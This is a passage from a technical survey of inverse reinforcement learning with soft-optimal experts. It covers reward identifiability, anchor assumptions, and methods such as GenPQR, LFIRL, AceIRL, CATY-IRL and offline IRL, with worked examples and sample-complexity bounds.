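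The method poorly suits an expert whose randomness is part of its policy. Suppose an expert chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.99 and $a_2$ with probability 0.01, and a single parameter controls these probabilities. The gradient is zero only if the two actions have the same reward, as they must for any optimal expert that takes both. To infer from the probabilities that the expert prefers $a_1$, the learner needs a behavioural model in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

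## Computing rewards when the expert's choices are partly random

A soft-optimal expert takes better actions more often than worse ones, but it takes every action sometimes. It maximises its expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. At each step the bonus is a positive number $\lambda$ times the entropy of the choice,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

which is zero if the expert always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely.

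Suppose there is one state, one step and two actions, with rewards of 0.85 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, and let $\lambda = 1$. Always taking $a_1$ earns 0.85 and no bonus. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 0.43 on average plus a bonus of 0.69, for a total of 1.12. Taking $a_1$ with probability 0.7 earns 0.60 on average plus a bonus of 0.61, for a total of 1.21, the highest total any probability gives.

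Over many steps, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda)},$$

where the Q-values include future bonuses. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. A small $\lambda$ brings the expert close to an optimal one, and a large $\lambda$ makes its choices nearly uniform. From here on $\lambda = 1$ unless the text says otherwise.

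A learner can reverse the calculation. If it knows that the expert takes $a_1$ with probability 0.7 and $a_2$ with probability 0.3, the reward for $a_1$ must exceed the reward for $a_2$ by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The probabilities determine only this difference, since rewards of 0.85 and 0 give the same probabilities as rewards of 0 and −0.85.

### All the rewards that fit

With more than one step, the probabilities determine differences between Q-values, and a Q-value includes both immediate and future rewards. As in the linear programmes, assume the agent acts forever with a discount factor $\gamma$. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives $\log \pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, the reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.

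The learner does not know $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function of the state can take its place. For every choice of $\nu$, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')\mid s,a]$$

makes the known policy soft-optimal, and no other rewards do.

To see why any $\nu$ works, suppose the value of the next state is $\nu(s')$. The Q-value of an action is then $\log\pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s)$. Because $\nu(s)$ is the same for all actions, it cancels in the formula for the policy, and the expert chooses with exactly the known probabilities. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values is $\nu(s)$, as assumed. When $\gamma$ is below 1, only one function can satisfy this condition, so $\nu$ is the true value function for that reward.

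In the corresponding formula for an optimal expert, the learner can also choose the loss from each action the expert never takes. Here, every action's loss relative to the value of the state is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which the learner knows.

The two states from the linear programming example, with the actions stay and switch and $\gamma = 0.9$, show how much freedom $\nu$ leaves. Suppose that from either state the expert goes to state 2 with probability 0.7 and to state 1 with probability 0.3. Three choices of $\nu$ give three rewards:

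| | $\nu = (0, 0)$ | $\nu = (0, 0.94)$ | $\nu = (0, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in state 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Reward for switching from state 1 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −2.16 |
| Reward for staying in state 2 | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| Reward for switching from state 2 | −1.20 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| Probability of pressing "switch" in state 1 once the switch has no effect | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

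With the first reward, the expert likes moving to state 2. With the second, it likes being in state 2 and does not care how it gets there. With the third, it dislikes leaving state 1 and does so only for the reward that follows. All three lead to the same policy while the switch works, but to different behaviour once it breaks, as the last row shows.

The first column is the logarithm of the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the value as constant in this way, which amounts to assuming that the expert is short-sighted.

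The choice of $\nu$ does not always matter. Under all three rewards, an agent that starts in state 1 and always heads for state 2 collects 8.47 more than one that always stays in state 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves more generally that the difference in return between any two policies is the same for every $\nu$ if the dynamics and discount factor are unchanged. The reward $\log\pi$ is therefore sufficient for ranking policies in the expert's own environment.

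### What the probabilities add

If the expert in the one-state problem is optimal and always takes $a_1$, knowing its policy rules out only half of the square of possible rewards. If the expert is soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$ and takes $a_1$ with probability 0.7, only a line remains, on which the rewards differ by 0.85. With a probability of 0.9, they differ by 2.20. A learner can therefore infer from a soft-optimal policy which action the expert prefers and by how much, but only in units of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 imply a difference of 0.085, and the learner cannot tell from the choices alone which value of $\lambda$ is right.

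As Cao and colleagues note, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent equations. This leaves $n$ numbers free, which are the values of $\nu$. With a million states and two actions, a learner who knows the policy exactly still has a million numbers to choose, one of which only sets the overall level of the reward.

The computed rewards depend on the assumed model of the expert's behaviour. The same policy, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, implies a reward difference of 0.85 between the two actions if the expert is soft-optimal and no difference if the expert is optimal. The policy cannot show that the soft-optimal model is wrong, because the formula produces a reward for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, including that of an expert who errs three times in ten.

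### The same model in econometrics

Economists derived the same formula from a different starting point. In their dynamic discrete-choice models, an agent adds up, for each action, the reward, the value of the consequences and a random shock, then takes the action with the highest total. Only the agent sees the shocks, so its choices look random to the analyst. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal expert. John Rust used such a model in 1987 to study when a bus company's maintenance chief replaced engines.

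Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993) starts from the choice probabilities, which are the known policy. With Gumbel shocks, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their values, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.3. Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) shows that to recover the rewards, the analyst must also specify the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's preferences regarding one reference action.

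### Assumptions that fix ν

A reference action, or anchor, is an action whose reward the learner knows in every state. Rust set it to zero for one of the two choices, and doing nothing is a common candidate. If the anchor $a_0$ has reward $g(s)$, the formula for the reward turns into an equation for $\nu$:

$$\nu(s) = g(s) - \log\pi(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')\mid s,a_0].$$

This is the equation for the value of always taking $a_0$ when the reward at each step is $g(s) - \log\pi(a_0\mid s)$, and it has exactly one solution.

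In the two-state example, suppose staying has reward zero in both states. Then $\nu$ is 12.04 in state 1 and 3.57 in state 2. Switching from state 1 has a reward of 8.47, and switching back has a reward of −8.47. State 1 is now more valuable because the expert can still collect the 8.47 for leaving it. If the learner instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the answer is the second column of the table, and state 2 is better. Both reward functions produce the same policy, so a wrong anchor can reverse the conclusion without the error being detectable from the data.

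*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces GenPQR, a method that relaxes the need for a fixed anchor. The learner has to know only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The anchor may also vary from state to state, or the average may come from a second set of records that contains outcomes but no actions, such as records of how patients fare under standard care.

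A learner can sometimes check the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. In the example, the probabilities in states 1 and 2 each require $0.9(\nu_2 - \nu_1) = 0.85$. If the expert stayed in state 2 with probability 0.6, the probabilities there would instead require $0.9(\nu_2 - \nu_1) = 0.41$, and no reward that depends only on the state would fit both states. But if all actions had the same consequences, the learner could infer nothing about $\nu$ from the probabilities.

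A learner can also observe the same expert in a second environment. If the expert presses the broken switch half the time, the reward in the second column of the table must be correct, up to a constant. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a working switch, the expert goes to state 2 with probability 0.70, 0.62 or 0.51 under the three rewards, respectively. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert under two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determines the reward up to a constant.

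Two environments can differ without being "sufficiently different." *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relates the condition to reward shaping, which adds terms to a reward that leave the policy unchanged. If some non-trivial change of $\nu$ in the first environment alters the reward in the same way as some change of $\nu$ in the second, the two policies are consistent with both the original reward and the altered one. For example, if a building has two rooms with no door between them in either environment, raising every reward in one room by the same amount changes none of the expert's choices, however else the environments differ. Learning which room the expert prefers requires an environment where the expert can move between them.

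A similar comparison is possible when the number of steps is fixed and the reward stays the same throughout. No rewards follow the last step, so the expert's choice probabilities there depend only on immediate rewards. If the expert is indifferent between staying and switching at the last step but goes to state 2 with probability 0.7 one step earlier, the change must come from the value of being in state 2.

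*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relaxes this assumption and lets the reward change over time, but as rarely as possible. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain the known policy within it, then starting a new one. It checks whether a single reward is enough by solving a system of linear equations, and uses a bisection search to keep the number of checks small.

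Always taking the longest interval is safe because the values at its end don't affect whether one reward can explain the expert's choices within it. If those values change, the learner can add the same change to $\nu$ at every step of the interval. This alters the reward equally at every step, so a single reward still works. Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest number of reward changes in polynomial time. If more than one reward achieves this number, the algorithm returns one of them.

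Their second assumption is that the rewards at all steps are combinations of a few features that the learner does not know in advance. If each step's rewards form one column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they replace it with a convex approximation. In both methods, a known policy gives exact linear equations for the reward and $\nu$, while an estimated policy requires some slack in those equations.

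In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose a reward by convention. From all the rewards that fit, they take the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits. In the two-state example this gives $\nu_2 - \nu_1 = 0.42$, which attributes the expert's preference partly to the move and partly to the destination. The convention always selects exactly one reward, which makes that reward a convenient target for statistics, but it gives no reason to think that this is the expert's actual reward.

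### What exact knowledge of the policy saves

Every probability in a soft-optimal expert's policy affects the reward, and it does so through its logarithm, which is very sensitive to small probabilities. A learner that estimates a probability $p$ by counting choices in $n$ visits to a state has a typical relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}.$$

The relative standard error of an estimated action probability falls to 10 per cent after 43 visits to the state if the action has probability 0.7, but only after 9,900 visits if it has probability 0.01. An error of 10 per cent shifts the logarithm of the probability, and therefore the reward, by about 0.1. After 100 visits, there is a 37 per cent chance that the learner has never seen the rarer action, in which case its estimated probability is zero and its estimated reward is minus infinity. A learner that can evaluate the policy as a function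 can compute $\log 0.01 = -4.61$ without visiting the state.

This error can grow on its way into the reward. GenPQR first estimates $\log\pi$ and then estimates the Q-values of the reference policy by regression on recorded transitions. If $g$ is known, the error in the recovered reward is at most

$$\sqrt{C_1}\,\Big[\,e_Q + \Big(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_2}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,e_\pi\Big],$$

where $e_Q$ is the error of the regression and $e_\pi$ is the error in $\log\pi$, both as root mean squares over the expert's states and actions. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how well the expert's data cover the reference policy and are at least 1. Even if both equal 1, a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the policy error by 10, because the learner adds up errors over all future steps.

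If the policy is known, $e_\pi$ is zero and the second term vanishes. The regression error remains, since the learner still has to find out where actions lead, and so does the factor $\sqrt{C_1}$. If the expert takes the anchor with probability 0.01, this factor is at least 10, because the records then contain few examples of what follows the anchor.

Belomestny and colleagues split the error of their least-squares reward into four parts. One comes from estimating the policy, and another from using that estimate again when averaging over the expert's actions. Both disappear when the policy is known. The other two come from approximating the dynamics with finitely many functions and from stopping an iterative calculation after a finite number of steps.

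The policy part can be large when states are continuous. For Q-values with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) and states of dimension $d$, the squared error after $N$ observations falls like $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\beta = 2$, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 316 times as much in six. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for rewards with a fixed $\nu$. The bound comes from uncertainty about the policy alone, so it applies even to a learner that knows the dynamics and $\nu$.

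Knowing the policy saves far fewer queries when the reward is linear in a few known features. In the environment that Lazzati and colleagues used for their lower bound, taking $a_1$ has the same feature in all of the million states, so a soft-optimal expert with a linear reward must take $a_1$ with the same probability everywhere. This rules out the odd expert, who differs in a single state, and the learner can pool its queries from all states to estimate one probability. The features also fix the level of the reward here, because $a_2$ has a feature of zero and therefore a reward of zero.

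Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with $n$ demonstrations and access to the environment, the squared error in the reward's weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. They measure this error only in the directions that behaviour can reveal. The result holds for finite or infinite state spaces and does not require the expert to visit every state.

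Methods for linear rewards can also avoid using $\log\pi$. The algorithm in Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, adjusts the reward until a soft-optimal agent's average features are similar to the expert's. If some reward in the class fits and the averages are accurate, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ environment samples to find a reward under which the expert's regularised return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Rare actions have little influence on the result because they contribute little to the averages.

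### Experiments with GenPQR

The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* use simulated soft-optimal experts, with five-dimensional states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an anchor with reward zero. Each result is an average over 100 random problems. In one comparison with five actions and 1,000 recorded episodes of ten steps, using the estimated $\log\pi$ directly as the reward gave a mean squared error of 3.40 and a correlation of 0.37 with the true reward. GenPQR, which used the same policy estimate but fixed $\nu$ with the anchor, had an error of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.72. With a better policy estimate, from ordinary supervised learning on the expert's actions, the error fell to 0.37.

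The older method DeepPQR also relies on an anchor action, but part of its learning uses only the steps where the expert took that action. With 2,500 episodes, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut those steps from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5 because it uses transitions from all actions.

One experiment compared GenPQR with a version that was given the true policy and the true average reward in each state, and had to estimate only the Q-values. The experiment had 20 actions, 2,500 episodes of behaviour and up to 5,000 separate episodes that recorded outcomes without actions. GenPQR estimated the policy from the first set of episodes and the average rewards from the second. With all the outcome data, its mean squared error was 0.210, compared with 0.097 for the version given the true policy and averages.

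This comparison changes both the policy and the outcome averages, but the policy probably accounts for most of the difference. Doubling the outcome data from 2,500 to 5,000 episodes lowered the error only from 0.217 to 0.210, so perfect averages alone probably wouldn't bring it near 0.097. The experts in these tests also suit the method. The code raises any estimated probability below 0.01 to about that level, so if an action's true probability were 0.001, its logarithm would be off by 2.3.

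### Reading rewards from a diffusion policy

Many robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so their policies can't be written as a table of probabilities. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. To make these corrections, the model learns the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the action, which points towards actions the expert is more likely to take. For a soft-optimal expert, this equals the gradient of the Q-value, apart from the factor $\lambda$ and an extra term if the expert's bonus favours some actions over others.

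The method, LFIRL, trains a network whose gradients match those of the diffusion policy. This recovers the Q-values except for an unknown amount in each state, which is again the freedom in $\nu$. LFIRL chooses this amount much as Belomestny and colleagues do, by keeping the squares of the implied rewards small, and also sets the value of states where the task has ended to zero. It then subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value to get the reward. LFIRL goes through its stages once, whereas most other methods alternate between adjusting a reward and retraining a policy for it.

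Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. Averaged over the six tasks, the correlation between the recovered and the true reward was 0.77 for LFIRL and 0.69 for the next best method. Its lowest correlation was 0.67, in the kitchen. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 0.43 to 1.87 hours, 41 to 69 per cent less than the fastest alternative on each task. Starting from an existing diffusion policy saved another 0.15 to 0.53 hours. When Chen and colleagues left out the step that fixes the unknown amount in each state, performance fell on the tasks they tested.

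The diffusion policies in these experiments are estimates trained on demonstrations. LFIRL can evaluate such a policy at any state, but the policy's outputs are only as good as its training data. Results got worse when the policies were trained on only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations. Replacing the diffusion model with another kind of generative model, trained for the same number of passes through the data, also gave weaker rewards, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less accurate gradients.

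## What can be recovered when the policy is only estimated

Most learners have only a sample of the expert's choices. The rewards they compute contain errors from both the estimated policy and the estimated dynamics, and more data reduces these two errors in different ways.

### Errors from the policy and errors from the dynamics

In 2021, Metelli and co-authors bounded the two errors separately for an agent that acts forever. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the bound to a fixed number of steps. The argument uses the formula that generates every feasible reward from a choice of values $V$ and losses $A$. If we put the same $V$ and $A$ into the formula with the estimated policy $\hat\pi^E$ and the estimated dynamics $\hat p$, we get a reward $\hat r$ that satisfies

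$$|r_h(s,a) - \hat r_h(s,a)| \le A_h(s,a)\,\Big|\mathbb{1}\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}\Big| + \Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s')\Big|.$$

The first term comes from the policy. The second comes from the dynamics and also arises when the policy is known. In the machine example, running the machine in the first shift is worth 0.2 less than servicing it. If the learner wrongly estimates that the operator sometimes runs it in that shift, the first term is 0.2.

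The second term shrinks gradually as data accumulate. The first term is the whole loss $A$ if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, and zero otherwise. More data makes this error less likely but doesn't reduce the loss when it occurs.

Lindner and colleagues write the first term with the difference between the true and estimated action probabilities instead of the indicators. The term is the same for deterministic policies, but it can be far too small for random ones. Suppose an expert with two actions takes the second 1 per cent of the time, and the learner has never seen it do so. If the learner returns rewards of 1 and −1, for which $A = 2$, the term would be 0.02, but the nearest feasible reward is 1 away. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) uses the indicators.

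### Exploring to learn both

A learner that can query the expert still has to decide where to do so. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that starts each episode in the same place, has to travel to any state it wants to learn about, and sees the expert's recommended action in the states it passes through. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the treasure at the end of another path but consider it too hard to reach, which the agent can find out only by trying that path.

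Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats a simple loop. It computes how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step, and then plans a policy that visits the places where more data would help most. It follows this policy for a number of episodes, recording transitions and the expert's actions, and updates its estimates. It stops when the remaining uncertainty, added up along an episode, is small enough. The width of the uncertainty at step $h$ is proportional to

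$$(H-h)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor and a cap, where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action there.

The full version of AceIRL also predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce the uncertainty, and it ignores policies that can no longer be optimal under the recovered reward. This reduces the exploration needed when the other policies are clearly worse. In simulations, AceIRL did much better than simpler exploration strategies.

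Zhao and colleagues calculate that AceIRL needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^2SA}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon}$$

episodes if its guarantee is to cover all choices of $V$ and $A$. Here $\pi_{\min}$ is again the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action that it takes at all. The second term is the cost of finding the expert's rare actions. In the online algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, which has a bound of the same form, that term disappears if the expert answers a different question. Instead of showing an action of its own, the expert says whether the action the learner has just taken is one it would ever take. A single answer then settles the matter for that state, action and step.

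Both terms grow with the number of states. Better exploration cannot avoid this growth when the goal is to recover the exact feasible set, because that set can change completely when the expert changes its action in a single state.

### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

Lazzati and colleagues therefore changed the goal. Their measure, (non)compatibility, is the amount by which the expert's policy falls short of the best achievable return under a candidate reward $r$:

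$$\bar{\mathcal{C}}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi^E}(r).$$

The feasible set consists of the rewards for which this quantity is zero. It is positive for all other rewards, and a small value means that the expert's behaviour would be nearly optimal under that reward.

They illustrate this with an expert who chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup, and takes the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | (Non)compatibility |
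|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup much better than both | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The feasible set excludes both the second and the third reward, although the second is close to the true reward and the third is almost its reverse.

The same grading removes the difficulty in the lower bound for expert queries, where the odd expert differs from the constant one in only one of the $S$ states. Under $\theta = 1$, the (non)compatibility is 0 for the constant expert and $1/S$ for the odd one. For every other $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the two values differ by at most $1/S$. A learner that never finds the odd state is therefore wrong by at most $1/S$.

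This relies on episodes starting in each state equally often. If 30 per cent of episodes started in the odd state, the odd expert would lose 0.3 under $\theta = 1$, but about 30 per cent of its demonstrations would then contain the deviation. A state affects the expert's return in proportion to how often the expert visits it, and it appears in demonstrations with the same frequency.

Grading alone does not remove the dependence on the number of states. If rewards can take any value in any state, the argument about linear mixture MDPs still applies. Suppose the demonstrations miss half of the states in the one-step environment, and take a reward that is 1 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$ in those states and zero everywhere else. Its (non)compatibility is 0 if the expert always takes $a_1$ in the missed states and 1 if the expert always takes $a_2$ there, so the learner's estimate is wrong by at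 least one half in one of the two cases. A reward that is linear in a few features can't take different values in the missed states if they have the same features as the others.

### CATY-IRL step by step

CATY-IRL estimates (non)compatibility in a linear MDP by exploring without a reward and then planning for each candidate reward, as a learner given the policy would. It accepts the candidate if the expert's return falls short of the best achievable return by less than a threshold.

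The learner uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's return, by averaging the features of the expert's choices. It does not use them to decide where to explore.

For each step $h$, it computes

$$\hat\psi_h = \frac{1}{\tau^E}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau^E}\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i),$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. Because the reward is linear, the estimated return of the expert under any candidate with weights $\theta_h$ is $\sum_h \langle\hat\psi_h,\theta_h\rangle$.

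In the example of the machine with a million readings, running has features (1, 0) and servicing has features (0, 1). Suppose the operator ran the machine in 20 per cent of the recorded first shifts and 90 per cent of the second. The average features are then $\hat\psi_1 = (0.2, 0.8)$ and $\hat\psi_2 = (0.9, 0.1)$. One candidate reward gives 1 for running in either shift and 0 for servicing. Under it, the operator's estimated return is 1.1 and the best possible return is 2, so the (non)compatibility is 0.9. Another candidate gives 1 for servicing in the first shift, 1 for running in the second, and 0 otherwise. The operator's estimated return is then 1.7 out of a possible 2, so the (non)compatibility is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm accepts the second candidate and rejects the first.

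The learner reduces the demonstrations to $dH$ numbers without estimating what the operator does at any particular reading. Here $dH$ is four, regardless of the number of readings.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true (non)compatibility for all candidate rewards at once, given

$$\tau^E \le \tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

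demonstrations and enough exploration. The bound does not depend on the number of states. For $H = d = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the number of demonstrations is

$$\frac{10^3\times 10}{0.01}\times\log 20 \approx 3 \text{ million},$$

ignoring constants. With the constants given in the proof of the 2025 paper, it is about 8.8 million.

An accuracy of 0.1 is demanding because returns can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. At an accuracy of 1, the first figure falls to about 30,000. The guarantee is also demanding because it covers every reward, including one that somebody picks after looking at the demonstrations. For a single reward fixed in advance, the learner only has to estimate one average return, and the same proof requires about 88,000 demonstrations at an accuracy of 0.1.

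The bound on exploration is the same as for a learner given the policy, including the large term omitted from the theorem. So according to these bounds, estimating the policy adds a few million demonstrations to at least a billion exploration episodes. The two learners produce different outputs, though, since one recovers the feasible set and the other grades candidates.

In a finite MDP without useful features, both bounds grow with the number of states. In this case CATY-IRL explores with RF-Express, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method for grading all rewards can use fewer episodes in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If there are only a few candidate rewards and the learner knows them before it explores, exploring for each one separately can take fewer episodes. For 1,000 states and $\delta = 0.05$, this holds for up to about 100 candidates, ignoring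 constants.

### What it means for a reward to be accepted

The threshold determines which mistakes are possible. Suppose we want the rewards with a true (non)compatibility of at most 0.3, and the estimates are accurate to 0.1. A threshold of 0.4 accepts all of these rewards, but may also accept others with true values up to 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 accepts only rewards within the 0.3 limit, but may miss some with true values above 0.1. If the estimates are accurate to $\epsilon$, the learner can keep every reward in the feasible set by setting the threshold to $\epsilon$, and every reward it accepts will have a true value of at most $2\epsilon$.

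An agent trained on an accepted reward may not behave like the expert, because acceptance only means that the expert does nearly as well as possible under that reward. Lazzati and colleagues add a fourth candidate to their example, with rewards of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup. Its (non)compatibility is 0.01, the same as for the reward that slightly prefers the cake. An agent trained on it would always choose the soup, which the expert hates, and would get −1 under the expert's true reward instead of 1.

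The feasible set has a similar weakness, since it contains rewards under which the muffin and the soup are equally good, but an agent could at least break that tie in the expert's favour. With a positive threshold, the expert's choice may be strictly worse than another, and a better planner is more likely to abandon it. Measuring the expert's performance more finely would not help, because an expert who always eats the muffin gives no information about whether it prefers the cake or the soup.

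Another problem is that (non)compatibility depends on the scale of the reward. If we multiply the reward that strongly favours the soup by 0.005, its (non)compatibility falls from 2 to 0.01, although it expresses the same preferences. Any reward passes a positive threshold if we scale it down enough. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only between rewards of similar size, for instance if we scale each candidate so that its largest absolute value is 1. Lazzati and colleagues also give a multiplicative version of the definition in an appendix.

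CATY-IRL tests one candidate reward at a time and does not propose any, but a learner can still search for candidates systematically. The best achievable return is the largest of many linear functions of the reward's weights, one for each policy, and the expert's return is a single linear function. Their difference is therefore convex in the weights, so if two rewards pass the test with exact values, their average does too. To improve a candidate, a learner can compare the average features of the candidate's optimal policy with the expert's and lower the weights of features that the optimal policy collects more often than the expert does. It has to keep the reward's scale fixed, or it may shrink the reward to zero.

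### When the learner cannot explore

A learner that has only recorded data may never find out what some actions do. Suppose all records of the machine show the operator servicing it in the first shift and running it in the second. Nobody has run it in the first shift, so the learner cannot estimate the probability $b$ that this would break it, even with more records of the same kind. Under the original reward, running first is worth $1 + (1-b) - b = 2 - 2b$, and servicing first is worth 1. The (non)compatibility is therefore 1 if $b = 0$ and 0 if $b$ is at least one half.

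Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, respond by bracketing the feasible set between two sets that a learner can determine from the data. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible under all dynamics that fit the records, and the outer set contains those that are feasible under at least one. They prove that no learnable sets bracket the feasible set more tightly. In the machine example:

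- A reward of 1 for servicing in the first shift and 0 for everything else is in both sets, since the operator is optimal whatever $b$ is.
- The original reward is only in the outer set.
- A reward of 1 for running in the first shift and 0 for everything else is in neither.

The original reward is not in the inner set because running earns more on the day, and the records do not show that running has worse consequences. In general, if the only data come from a deterministic expert, the inner set contains only rewards under which the expert's action has the highest immediate reward in every state it visits. Lazzati and colleagues call this a "bitter lesson". The learner cannot distinguish an expert that gives up immediate reward for later reward from one that prefers the action itself. To tell them apart, the learner needs records in which someone else, such as a less careful operator, tries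 the other actions.

Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets by treating the observed frequencies as the true dynamics. Its sample bounds also treat the policy and the dynamics differently. The number of expert demonstrations needed does not depend on the accuracy $\epsilon$, while the number of records of other behaviour grows with $1/\epsilon^2$.

With finite data, IRLO may put an infeasible reward in the inner set or leave a feasible one out of the outer set. A second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this by considering all dynamics close enough to the observed frequencies. It includes a reward in the inner set only if the reward passes under the least favourable of these dynamics, and excludes it from the outer set only if it fails under the most favourable. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two at any sample size, provided that the demonstrations show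 all the states the expert visits. With little data, the inner set may be very small and the outer set very large. A designer can accept a particular reward if it is in the inner set and reject it if it is outside the outer set, but a reward between the two remains undecided. Checking a reward takes a number of operations proportional to $HS^2A$.

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to (non)compatibility. Their offline algorithm plans twice for each candidate, first assuming that every untried action leads to the best possible next state, then that it leads to the worst. This gives an upper and a lower limit, which are 1 and 0 for the machine's original reward. The method works only for finite state spaces of moderate size, and they leave linear MDPs to future work.

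Zhao and colleagues use pessimism for a different purpose, to make the recovered reward safe to use. They estimate what they call the reward mapping, the formula that turns each choice of $V$ and $A$ into a reward. They then subtract from every estimated reward a penalty at least as large as the possible error from both the policy and the dynamics. With high probability, the resulting estimate $\hat r$ is nowhere higher than the reward $r$ that the true mapping gives for the same $V$ and $A$.

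To see why underestimating is safe, let $\pi$ be an optimal policy for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ an optimal policy for $\hat r$. If the two rewards give $\pi$ returns within $\epsilon$ of each other, then

$$J^{\hat\pi}(r) \;\ge\; J^{\hat\pi}(\hat r) \;\ge\; J^{\pi}(\hat r) \;\ge\; J^{\pi}(r) - \epsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat r$ is never higher than $r$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. The estimate therefore only has to be accurate along one good policy. Elsewhere it may be far too low, but it must not be too high, since a planner would seek out any action whose reward is overestimated. In the machine example, running in the first shift gets the maximum penalty because nobody has tried it, so an agent trained on the estimate continues to service the machine.

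The learner still does not know which $V$ and $A$ belong to the expert's real reward, but whichever they are, the matching estimate is guaranteed to be safe for planning.

If the data consist of full demonstrations and accuracy matters only along the expert's path, the method needs on the order of $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The factor $\log\mathcal N$ measures how many value functions the guarantee must cover. It can be as large as $S$, up to logarithmic factors, but is smaller if the learner considers only a few value functions. Apart from this factor, the bound resembles those for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder in this setting.

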